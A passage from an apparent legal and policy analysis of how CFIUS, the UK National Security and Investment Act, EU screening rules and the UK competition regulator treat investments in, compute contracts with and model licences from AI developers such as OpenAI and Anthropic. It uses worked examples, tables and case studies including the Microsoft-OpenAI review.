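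The third is involvement in substantive decisionmaking, other than by voting shares. This test is easy to meet, because involvement includes "providing input into a final decision" or advising the person who makes it. A consultation right like those the FTC found in the cloud partnerships could bring a foreign shareholder's whole investment before CFIUS. The decisions can concern research budgets, supply arrangements, pricing, security or partnerships, but they must relate to critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Purely administrative decisions do not count.

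The status of model weights therefore matters again. Suppose a foreign fund buys 2 percent of a developer that makes only AI models and is a TID US business because of its users' health data.

| Right that comes with the 2 percent | Model weights are a critical technology | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Covered | Covered |
| Input on how long to keep users' health data | Covered | Covered |
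| Full access to unpublished training methods | Covered | Not covered |
| Veto over model releases | Covered | Covered only if the veto amounts to control |

A fund with an observer at board meetings would therefore be subject to review even if the observer never spoke, but a fund that learned how to train the developer's best model could escape it. That second fund would also be subject to review if the Commerce Department reimposed export controls on model weights, or if it had never formally lifted them.

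### Convertible notes and loans

A convertible note counts as an investment even while it is still debt, because it is a "contingent equity interest", which the definition of investment includes. CFIUS must decide whether to count the rights that the holder will get only when the note converts. eCFR's *§ 800.308 Timing rule for a contingent equity interest* lists three factors: how soon conversion is likely, whether it depends on something the investor controls, and whether anyone can reasonably work out now how much equity and which rights the investor will get.

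In the rule's first example, a note converts only after an event whose timing the investor can't control, into a number of shares that nobody can yet calculate. CFIUS disregards the note for now but may reconsider it when conversion is imminent. In the second example, the holder can convert the note at any time after six months and would then own half the company, so CFIUS may count the rights it would gain by converting from the start.

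A note that converts at the developer's next funding round, at whatever price that round sets, looks more like the first example. A foreign supplier's note with a conversion cap that the supplier alone could waive, like the cap in Amazon's notes, would be closer to the second, because the supplier would decide how much of its debt became stock. In either case, any right that takes effect immediately counts. For example, a supplier that gets an observer seat on the day it buys the note can't avoid review by arguing that the note may never convert.

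Notes also affect when the parties must file. A mandatory filing is due at least 30 days before the completion date. eCFR's *§ 800.206 Completion date* sets that date at the first transfer of any ownership interest, including a contingent one, or the first relevant change in rights. The deadline can therefore fall before the investor buys the note, perhaps years before it owns a share. When the Treasury was writing the 2020 rule, commenters pointed out that they might have to file for a note that CFIUS would then disregard.

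An ordinary loan is not a covered deal by itself, even if the borrower pledges its assets as security. It becomes one when the terms give the lender rights a shareholder would have. In an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.306 Lending transactions*, a foreign bank's loan to a TID US business is a covered investment because the bank gets one of the business's fifteen board seats and a right to dividends. Since the bank gets both, the example doesn't establish whether the seat alone would make the loan a covered investment.

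A foreign lender that takes over shares or a business after the borrower defaults can face the same review as a buyer, and CFIUS can start looking at the deal when default is imminent. It matters whether the lender takes a business or only assets. In one example in CustomsMobile's copy of § 800.301, a foreigner buys an empty warehouse, which is not a business. In another, the buyer also gets the staff, customer list, equipment and software, which together make it a business. By the same reasoning, a foreign lessor that repossessed its chips from a bankrupt developer probably wouldn't need clearance, while one that took over a working data centre with its engineers and customers probably would.

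### Investment funds and later changes in rights

Foreign governments often invest through private funds. The general partner of such a fund makes the decisions, and the limited partners supply most of the money. In one of the control examples, two limited partners each have 49 percent of a partnership and the general partner has 2 percent, but the general partner alone controls it. If the limited partners can veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on companies' boards, all three control it.

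A fund that invests mostly Gulf money can therefore count as an American investor if Americans run it and the Gulf investors stay passive. A foreign limited partner may sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment in the companies the fund buys. Section 800.307 allows this only if the general partner is not foreign, the committee does not control the fund's decisions, and the limited partner does not get access to the companies' technical information. Checking these conditions requires reading the agreement between the fund and its investors, which the developer may never have seen.

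CFIUS can also review a change in an existing foreign investor's rights, even if the investor buys no more stock. In one example, a foreign investor owns 10 percent of a company without any special rights, and the company later lets the investor appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer. In another, the company expands its board and gives the investor a seat. If Microsoft had been foreign and OpenAI a TID US business, CFIUS could have reviewed Microsoft's 2023 observer seat on the same basis.

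A developer in financial trouble may give a foreign shareholder new rights in return for more time to pay, without anyone thinking of it as an investment. Side letters and amended supply contracts are therefore worth reading after the original deal has closed.

### Compute and licence contracts without equity

A foreign company that supplies compute to a developer and receives only money has normally made no investment for CFIUS to review. The definition of a transaction covers mergers, purchases of ownership interests, joint ventures and conversions of notes. It also covers a long-term lease in which the lessee makes substantially all the business decisions, as if it were the owner. In one example, however, a foreign company's 99-year concession to run an American toll road is not a transaction, because the American owner keeps responsibility for safety and security, monitors how the company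 runs the road and can end the agreement for breaches.

An exclusive cloud contract gives the provider far less than the toll road operator gets. CFIUS therefore probably could not review a contract that let a foreign data centre company cut off a developer's compute on 90 days' notice, even though that right would give the company leverage over the developer. If the company also owned 1 percent of the developer, CFIUS might be able to review a contract that gave it a new say in significant decisions, because that could count as a change in the company's rights. It is therefore worth checking whether the supplier or any affiliate holds stock in the developer, however little.

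Licences work in much the same way. In another example, a foreigner who buys only proprietary software from an American company has not bought a US business. Buying the customer lists, trademarks, branding and website as well would make it the purchase of a US business. Licensing a copy of a model's weights is presumably even further from buying a business than buying software outright. Export controls, if any applied, could still stop the developer from sending the weights abroad. A deal in which a foreign company licensed the models, hired the research team and took over the customers would be much closer to an acquisition.

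CFIUS can review any arrangement that the parties designed to evade the rules. This makes it risky to split a deal into a harmless share purchase and a separate contract that contains the sensitive rights.

### Mandatory filing and deals that nobody files

Most filings are voluntary, but two kinds of deal must go to CFIUS before they close. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets out the first. A foreign investor must file if it acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, the 49 percent threshold applies to the state's stake in the general partner, so a state could supply nearly all of the fund's money without triggering the rule.

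Whether the parties must file can depend on the chain of ownership. Suppose a foreign state owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of an investor that buys 30 percent of a developer. The regulation treats a majority owner as owning everything, so the state's interest in the investor is 75 percent and the parties must file. If the holding company owned only 49 percent of the investor, the state's interest would be 75 percent of 49 percent, or 36.75 percent, and this rule would not require a filing.

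The second trigger concerns technology and can apply even if the investor's stake in the developer is below 25 percent. According to the Treasury Department, the parties must file if the developer would need certain US government authorisations to export its critical technology to the investor or to some of the investor's owners. Whether this applies to a model developer again depends on what the export control lists contain.

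A small Gulf stake in a developer would therefore often escape both triggers. A 2 percent stake is far below the first trigger's threshold, and the second applies only where a controlled technology is involved. Holding non-voting stock makes the first even less likely to apply, although the regulation's definition of a voting interest includes a right to vote on "other matters affecting the entity". A lawyer might argue over whether that definition covers stock such as Anthropic's Class N, which carries a vote only where the law requires one.

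Parties who skip a mandatory filing risk a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. For a multibillion-dollar investment, the maximum is therefore the value of the deal. CFIUS formally found two breaches of the filing requirement in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) notes that CFIUS publicly announced no civil penalties that year, compared with five in 2024, but argues that the committee has not retreated from enforcement.

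Skipping a voluntary filing also leaves a deal exposed to later review. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires. The committee could therefore order an investor to sell years after the purchase. A cleared deal normally gets a "safe harbor": CFIUS won't reopen it unless someone misled the committee or broke the conditions. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible unfiled deals, looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. The chance of an inquiry seems small for an average deal, but it is probably much higher for a publicised stake in one of the best-known AI companies, since CFIUS searches press reports and commercial databases and takes tips.

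The parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS must respond to a declaration within 30 days, though it may respond by asking for a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15.

| CFIUS cases in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140, of which 51 were mandatory |
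| Declarations cleared | 92 |
| Declarations for which CFIUS requested a full notice | 36 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| Notices with conditions of some kind | 25 |
| Reviews involving critical technology companies | 166 |

The number of notices includes refilings, so it overstates the number of separate deals. More than half of the notices went to an investigation, and parties commonly withdrew and refiled to get more time to negotiate conditions. A developer that needs an investor's money by a particular date should allow time for both.

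### Conditions on approved deals

CFIUS can allow a deal on conditions, which it calls mitigation. The conditions it used in 2025 included limits on sharing technical information, separate computer networks, restrictions on communication between the investor and the American business, and government approval before the investor increases its stake. Some companies had to appoint a security officer, director or board observer approved by the US government. At the end of the year the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits.

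For an AI developer, typical conditions might keep the investor's staff out of the buildings and systems where the developer stores its weights, and require a security officer to approve visits. These conditions would reduce the foreign investor's influence but would also give the US government some influence over the developer. Some agreements require a company to consult officials before making certain business decisions, or to get their non-objection before moving data to a new location. A developer under such an agreement might need the government's consent to change cloud providers. Anyone mapping who influences a developer should look for a national security agreement as well as the investors' contracts.

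### The fast track and the outbound rule

The Trump administration wants faster reviews for investors it trusts. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a Known Investor Program, under which frequent investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before filing a particular deal. The Treasury tested the program with a group of repeat filers and asked for public comments in February 2026. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that an official expected the program to start in 2027.

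The proposed criteria do not limit the programme to particular countries. They focus on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). A Gulf fund that files often could therefore qualify, but business in China might count against it. Pillsbury stresses that membership would not guarantee approval of any deal. Membership would save time on questions about who the investor is, but CFIUS would still examine what rights the investor gets.

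The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would require Americans to report some outbound investments in sensitive technologies linked to countries of concern and would prohibit others. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would cover AI in countries such as China and Russia, but only for investments above $50,000 and with exceptions for many stock purchases. Because the rule is aimed at investments linked to those countries, it would not fill the gap for American suppliers that invest in American developers.

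### Gulf investment in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf states are the most prominent foreign government investors in American AI developers. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. MGX was also one of the first backers of Stargate, a venture announced in January 2025 to build data centres for OpenAI, so it has an interest in both OpenAI and its compute.

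None of these funds is publicly known to have a board or observer seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. If a fund has only a small stake, no special access to technology and no say over decisions, its investment fails the fifth question and CFIUS can't review it, even if it is worth billions of dollars. Stargate is a joint venture, which CFIUS can review only if a partner contributes a US business that a foreigner could then control. Cash, land and equipment don't necessarily make up a business, so the rules for business investments may not cover a foreign partner in a newly built data centre, though separate rules on real estate near sensitive sites could apply.

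No CFIUS review of these stakes is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none took place. The law requires the committee to keep filings confidential, including whether anyone filed, and its annual report does not name the companies. The main exception is a presidential decision, which the president must announce. In one case that reached the press, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reportedly had to sell its stake in the AI chip start-up Rain AI after a CFIUS review.

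Published totals show that Gulf investors deal with CFIUS regularly. Investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, second only to China's 87. Forty-two of the 61 concerned finance, information and services, the category most likely to include AI companies. Saudi investors accounted for ten notices and Qatari investors for five.

Some of the influence that worries developers would not appear in any filing. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would seek Gulf money but wanted it to be purely financial. He worried that the prospect of more money in future rounds could give investors soft power over the company. An investor can have this influence without a board seat or veto, because the developer expects to need the investor's money again. CFIUS looks for rights and access that an investor has acquired,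 which do not include a developer's expectation of future funding.

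## Testing a deal under the UK National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and covers rights over assets as well as stakes in companies. Unlike CFIUS, the UK government can therefore review an American supplier's stake in an American developer that does business in the UK, or a model licence that comes without shares.

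A minister decides each case on the advice of officials in the Investment Security Unit. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government announced in July 2026 that it would move the unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Someone assessing a deal can apply the Act in this order:

1. Does the developer, or the asset, have a link to the UK? If not, the Act doesn't apply.
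2. Does the buyer's holding cross 25, 50 or 75 percent of the shares or votes, or do its votes let it pass or block the company's resolutions? If not, go to question 4.
3. Does the company carry on AI work in the UK that the regulations list, or work in another of the 17 listed areas? If so, the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval. If not, the government can still review the deal.
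4. Does the buyer gain material influence, meaning the ability to affect the company's policy without deciding it? If so, the government can review the deal.
5. Does the deal let anyone use an asset, or control how others use it? If so, the government can review that too, even if no shares change hands.

The government opens a full review by "calling in" a deal, whether or not anyone has notified it. Even if a deal meets the Act's technical criteria, the government can call it in only if it reasonably suspects a possible risk to national security, according to its annual report for 2024-25, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025).

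### The UK link

A company formed abroad qualifies if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to British customers and have staff in London, so both clearly qualify. A developer in Paris that only sold model access to British customers over the internet would also qualify, though it probably wouldn't under the equivalent CFIUS test.

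An asset abroad qualifies if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. Model weights stored in Virginia could qualify if a company uses them to answer questions from users in Leeds.

The duty to notify is narrower than the call-in power because it applies only when the company itself carries on the listed work in the UK. The government can call in an investment in a foreign developer that only sells to British customers from abroad, but the investor doesn't have to notify the government.

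### Shares, votes and resolutions

The thresholds are more than 25 percent, more than 50 percent, and 75 percent or more. A purchase triggers the duty to notify when it crosses one of them, so a tiny purchase can trigger the duty while a large one that stays between two thresholds does not.

| Buyer's holding before and after | Crosses a threshold? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 percent | No |
| 24 to 26 percent | Yes |
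| 26 to 49 percent | No |
| 49 to 51 percent | Yes |
| 60 to 75 percent | Yes |

The Act tests an investor's share of the company's capital separately from its votes, so non-voting stock can count. A supplier that kept buying stock like Anthropic's Class N could cross 25 percent without having a vote at an ordinary meeting. Amazon and Google are each well below that threshold. Their combined holdings are about 28 percent, but the Act adds holdings together only when investors have agreed to exercise their rights jointly, and nothing public suggests that these two have.

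Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI is above the lowest threshold. Whether Microsoft crossed that threshold when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 depends on how the law would treat the profit rights Microsoft held before. There may have been an unpublicised UK review, since the government publishes its final orders but, as Goodwin notes, not its other decisions.

The resolutions test covers voting rights that let a shareholder pass or block a whole class of resolution. British companies need 75 percent of the votes to pass their most important resolutions, so a holder of slightly more than 25 percent can normally block them. A veto over a short list of subjects probably doesn't meet this test, though it can still count towards material influence.

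A convertible note doesn't normally count as shares until it converts. As with CFIUS, a holder who can convert at any time can rely less on this rule, and the note's other terms can give a holder influence from the first day.

### Which AI work requires notification

The regulations of 2021 define AI broadly and then narrow it by purpose. According to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance on the 17 areas, the buyer has to ask two things about the company. It must research AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it. The work must also serve one of three applications:

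- identifying or tracking people, objects or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

This wording predates ChatGPT's public release and doesn't fit general-purpose models well. A leading developer would have a weak argument that its chatbot is for conversation and coding rather than any of the three purposes, because the guidance gives speech recognition, image classification and the discovery of software vulnerabilities as examples. A London team that trains a model to do any of these is probably doing listed work, while a London office that only sells subscriptions probably isn't.

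The same wording also covers many companies of little interest to national security. In July 2025 the government proposed a replacement, set out in the draft *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). The draft dropped the three applications. Condition A would cover a company that develops, produces or modifies technology using an AI system that consumers can't get, or that does so to create an AI system or change what one can do. Condition B would cover companies that test AI systems for safety, security, disinformation or dangerous capabilities.

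The draft excluded businesses that used consumer AI as an internal tool, but it still looked too wide to some of those who responded. A bank that built software around an AI system sold only to businesses might have met Condition A, for example. The government confirmed a narrower version on 12 March 2026, in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to the consultation. It will exclude:

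- routine business use of AI systems, including those not sold to consumers
- use of AI licensed from someone else
- certain modifications and tests that companies carry out when they deploy AI in the ordinary course of business

The government will split Condition A and limit it to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's listed changes do not include one. A small company that builds a narrow AI system could therefore still be covered.

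The revision could also affect companies that check developers' work. Under the July draft, a cloud provider buying 30 percent of a British firm that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities would have had to notify the government. The government has since said it will reconsider which kinds of testing to include, so that they relate directly to national security. Safety testing of the most advanced models seems likely to remain covered, since even respondents who wanted a narrower rule gave it as an example of what to keep.

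The March decision did not change the law by itself, and the 2021 definition appears to be still in force. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) described the legislation as something the government intended to bring to Parliament. On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. The 2021 definition is in the UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), regulations that both Houses of Parliament had to approve. Anyone signing a deal should check the official text (number 1264 of 2021) for amendments.

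In *It's that time of the year again*, Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026) were unsure in July how much of the wider reform would survive the change of prime minister. Their doubts were mainly about proposals to exempt internal reorganisations and insolvency appointments, not the AI definition.

A frontier developer's UK subsidiary that trains or improves advanced models is probably covered now and would be more clearly covered under the new definition, because its business is creating AI systems. The government is removing users of AI from the definition but keeping the companies that make it.

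Suppose a supplier buys 30 percent of an American developer that owns all of a London research company. The Act treats an investor as indirectly holding a subsidiary's shares only if the investor has a majority stake, or equivalent control, in each company above the subsidiary. The supplier's 30 percent stake in the parent therefore doesn't cross a threshold in the London company. The supplier would have to notify the government only if the parent itself did listed work in the UK, for instance through a branch. The government could still call in the deal if the supplier gained material influence. A buyer of 51 percent of the parent would indirectly hold the subsidiary's shares and have to notify the government.

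### Material influence

In principle, a shareholding of any size can give material influence. The Act takes the phrase from merger law, so the best official account of its meaning is the guidance from the UK competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the CMA's long-standing approach, a company's policy means the management of its business, including its strategic direction. A stake above 25 percent will generally give material influence. The CMA may examine any stake of 15 percent or more, and it occasionally examines smaller ones. It considers the whole relationship, so several weak rights can together give material influence.

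**Board seats and observers.** One director out of nine can't win a vote alone, but the guidance also takes into account the director's expertise and standing. If the other eight rely on a cloud provider's director for estimates of compute costs, that director may influence the budget. For an observer, the evidence would have to show that the board tends to follow the wishes of the observer's employer. CFIUS doesn't need to prove this.

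Information rights let an investor see a developer's accounts or training plans, but not change them. They can add to the holder's influence when the holder can also act on what it learns. For example, a supplier about to renegotiate its prices could use the knowledge that the developer plans to move to a competitor's chips. A right to be consulted before the board decides is stronger evidence of influence than a right to receive a report afterwards.

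Under the CMA's guidance, a lender can gain material influence over a company that depends on it so heavily that the lender could threaten to withdraw the money unless the company follows a particular policy. Vetoes that go beyond what the lender needs to protect its loan also suggest material influence. The same reasoning extends naturally to compute, and the CMA relied partly on OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's compute when it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The argument is much weaker for a developer with four interchangeable suppliers than for a developer with one.

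The government has used this part of the Act against small stakes. A briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes two deals in which the government imposed conditions even though the investor would hold less than 25 percent. In one, an investor from the United Arab Emirates sought a 12.8 percent stake in Paragraf, a British maker of graphene electronics. Stakes of that size are common in AI financing. Paragraf makes sensitive hardware, so the case doesn't show that officials would treat a similar holding in a chatbot company the same way. Still, an investor can't rely on staying under 25 percent to avoid conditions.

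### Why a model licence can count as an acquisition

Under the Act, an asset can be land, movable property, or "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act's examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights and confidential training methods fit this description.

A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. Ownership doesn't have to change, and a licence doesn't have to be exclusive. A partner that receives a copy of a model and a licence to run it gains control because it can now use an asset it couldn't use before.

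An amendment to a contract can count as a new acquisition. In October 2025, OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after AGI, which gave Microsoft the use of assets it could not have used under the earlier contract. The April 2026 amendment reduced Microsoft's control by making its licence non-exclusive, so that change would not count by itself.

Read literally, the rule even covers a business that pays for API access to a model, since it acquires a right to use the model. The Act exempts most purchases by consumers but not ordinary business customers. In practice, most of these deals avoid review because they raise no suspected security risk. Officials are far more likely to care about a licence that lets a partner take the weights away and remove the model's safeguards than about a subscription the developer can cancel.

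Notification is voluntary for asset acquisitions, so a licensee can either notify the government to find out whether it objects, or sign the licence and accept the risk of a later call-in.

### The University of Manchester licence

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a licence. On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited an agreement between the University of Manchester and Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The licence would have let the company use the university's intellectual property in two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to develop, test, manufacture and sell products. These sensors process images on the chip that captures them, so a robot or drone can react without sending every picture to a separate computer.

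The case follows the asset test closely:

| Step | Manchester licence | A comparable model licence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Designs and know-how for the sensors | Weights, code or training methods |
| UK link | A British university held the rights | A London team developed the model, or it serves UK users |
| Right acquired | A licence to use the technology in products | A licence to run or modify the model |
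| Shares acquired | None | None |
| Security concern | Possible military use, once the company had the technology | Possible military or cyber use, once the licensee has the weights |
| Result | Prohibited | Depends on the licensee, the model and the safeguards |

The published order gave two main reasons. The technology had both civilian and military uses and might help build capabilities that threatened the UK, and the risk would arise when the company received the intellectual property. The second reason would apply at least as strongly to model weights, because a government can order an investor to sell shares years later but can't be sure that a licensee has deleted every copy of a file.

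The order is a good precedent for whether the Act applies to a licence, but a much weaker guide to how the government would decide a case involving an American cloud provider. The licensee was Chinese, and the government has consistently treated Chinese buyers as a higher risk. It could allow a licence to a company from an allied country, with conditions on where the weights are stored and who can access them.

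The government has continued this approach since the minister who began it left the role. The only deal it blocked in the year to March 2026 also concerned assets. According to RUSI, a planned joint venture with a Chinese partner was to acquire tangible and intangible assets from Versarien, a British advanced materials company.

### Contracts for compute alone

A supplier that provides compute and receives only money probably doesn't gain control of anything under the Act. It acquires no shares or votes, and it already owns the chips. It may store the developer's weights, but agreeing to store them doesn't give it a right to use them. If the contract also let the supplier run the model for its own customers, that part would be a licence.

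A developer that reserves a whole British data centre, rather than its supplier, may gain control of an asset, because servers are movable property and the contract gives the developer a right to use them. The government could call in that contract if it distrusted the developer, but this would not address the supplier's influence.

Material influence is the more plausible basis for applying the Act to the supplier. The acquirer must gain a right or interest "in, or in relation to," the company, which doesn't obviously require shares. A provider's right to stop deliveries on 90 days' notice seems a poor fit because it concerns the provider's own services. A right in the same contract to approve the developer's model releases would fit much better, since it concerns the developer's policy. No published order is known to have treated an ordinary compute contract as control of a company, so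 a lawyer would have to argue the point largely from first principles.

The position changes if the supplier also buys shares, because the Act counts the new rights together with those the supplier already holds. A 5 percent stake might give a passive fund little influence but give material influence to a company that already supplies most of the developer's compute.

The UK government plans to add all data centres run by third parties, and certain cloud providers, to the sectors in which buyers must notify it of acquisitions. Respondents asked for a minimum size, but the government refused because small sites can be critical and one buyer could acquire many of them. Once the change takes effect, an investor acquiring more than 25 percent of a company that runs a British data centre for AI developers would have to notify the government, but the company's supply contracts would not require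 notification.

### Void deals, penalties and time limits

If a buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the acquisition is automatically void, as Mills & Reeve's *NSIA annual report 2025/26* (2026) explains. In law, the buyer never acquired the shares. The developer could have spent the buyer's money before anyone noticed, and later decisions that relied on the buyer's votes would be open to challenge. It is less clear how a Delaware court would treat a purchase of shares in an American company if the purchase was void under British law.

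The parties can apply for retrospective validation, which makes the deal legally valid if the government approves the application. The government still assesses whether the deal poses a national security risk. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), two of the nine final orders that year came from such applications.

The maximum civil penalty is £10 million or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, and completing a deal without approval can also be a crime. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) notes that the government has never imposed a penalty for failing to notify. In 2025-26 the government found 42 potential offences and accepted assurances that they would not recur. For now, the prospect of a void deal is a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

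For a deal that didn't require notification, the government can issue a call-in notice up to five years after completion, but must do so within six months of becoming aware of the deal, so publicising it can shorten the period of uncertainty. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to notify and didn't. CFIUS has no such deadline for reviewing a deal that nobody filed.

Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts a second period of 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45 working days, and again if the buyer agrees. The clock stops while the parties answer formal requests for information. Clifford Chance puts the median time from notification to a final order at 122 working days, or nearly six months, which is a long wait for a developer that needs the money for its next chip payment.

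### How often the government intervenes in AI deals

The government reports its decisions by year to the end of March.

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Of these, mandatory | 954 | 1,135 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Called in without any notification | 7 | 6 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 1 | 1 |
| Penalties | 0 | 0 |

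The government reviews AI deals more often than it issues orders on them. In 2024-25, AI was associated with 29 percent of the 35 called-in cases that ended without an order, or about ten. In 2025-26, the Cabinet Office reports call-ins in 16 of the 17 areas, and Clifford Chance identifies synthetic biology as the exception, so the government called in at least one AI deal. The firm does not list AI among the areas associated with that year's nine final orders. Three of those orders concerned data infrastructure, so a developer's supplier may currently be more likely to face conditions than the developer.

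The spreadsheet accompanying the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026), the annual report for 2025-26, contains the number of AI notifications. One deal can belong to several areas, so a count for AI will include defence and robotics companies as well as model developers. The planned change to the definition should make little difference to the total, since the UK government estimated in 2025 that its draft definition would remove between one and ten notifications a year.

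Buyers associated with the UK accounted for 72 percent of accepted notifications, 52 percent of call-ins and five of the nine final orders in 2025-26. The government can associate one deal with several countries, and some of those deals also had foreign buyers. Chinese buyers were far more likely to face a full review. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that they were associated with 2 percent of notifications but 30 percent of call-ins. American buyers, who include most of the large compute suppliers, were associated with 28 percent of accepted notifications, 23 percent of call-ins and two final orders.

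Eight of the nine orders allowed the deal to go ahead on conditions. White & Case's examples of conditions include security requirements for information, buildings and staff, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions. Some orders have also protected British access to a technology. RUSI describes a 2025 order that required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. A similar order for an AI developer could limit a foreign owner's freedom to withdraw a model from British users.

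### The European Union's revised rules

EU member states run their own screening systems, and a 2019 regulation mainly requires them to cooperate and share information. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement. It would require every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive fields, including certain AI technologies, and would extend to purchases made through an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls. It sets no minimum shareholding. A minority stake would count if it let the investor participate effectively in managing or controlling the company, so a small holding with board rights or strong vetoes could be covered, but a purely financial one would not. Unlike the UK Act, the replacement would not cover a model licence without an investment. Under the agreement, the new rules would apply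 18 months after they enter into force, which means mid-2027 at the earliest. Until then, an investor in a developer such as France's Mistral has to check the national law.

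## How competition authorities judged the same kinds of contract

Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA, the UK competition regulator, ruled on five AI partnerships. It publishes its reasons, with confidential passages removed, even when it decides that it has no power to act. These decisions are the fullest public account of how officials weigh shares, compute contracts and licences together. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and the UK government publishes little about the deals it clears under the NSI Act.

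In each case the CMA first had to decide whether there was a merger to review. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control and either the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million in the 2024 cases) or the two together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to act once a deal has closed and the main facts are known.

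### The question in the OpenAI case

UK merger law recognises two levels of control above material influence. An investor with de facto control can determine a company's policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest has legal control. A move from one level to a higher one can count as a new merger, so the CMA can review an investor again even if it took no action before.

The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. Microsoft accepted this during the review, but the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed. The CMA had not looked into the deal at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft briefed the CMA in February 2023 on its latest investment, of $10 billion, officials decided that its level of influence had not changed.

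The CMA had only to decide whether Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control. It began examining this in December 2023, after Microsoft supported Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive. Its eventual finding of "no change of control" therefore means that Microsoft still had material influence but had not gained de facto control.

The CMA sees no "bright line" between influence and de facto control. A veto is normally a form of influence, because its holder can stop a proposal but can't choose what happens instead. For example, a cloud provider that can refuse capacity for a new product can block its launch. The provider would have de facto control if the developer in practice launched whatever products the provider wanted.

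OpenAI's account changed during the review. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. OpenAI had reason to play down Microsoft's influence while it wanted the review to end, and to stress it once it wanted better terms. The companies' internal documents, which the CMA relied on heavily, are probably better evidence than either account.

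### How the CMA weighed the evidence

**Investment and governance.** Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but had few formal rights, and its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. But internal documents showed that Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.

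Other evidence suggested that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was limited. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from investors other than Microsoft, and got a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent. Officials also concluded that Microsoft had been influential in Altman's return but had not driven it.

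OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA classed this right as a financial investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft appears to have used the same leverage in October 2025, when it agreed to the restructuring and obtained its licence through 2032.

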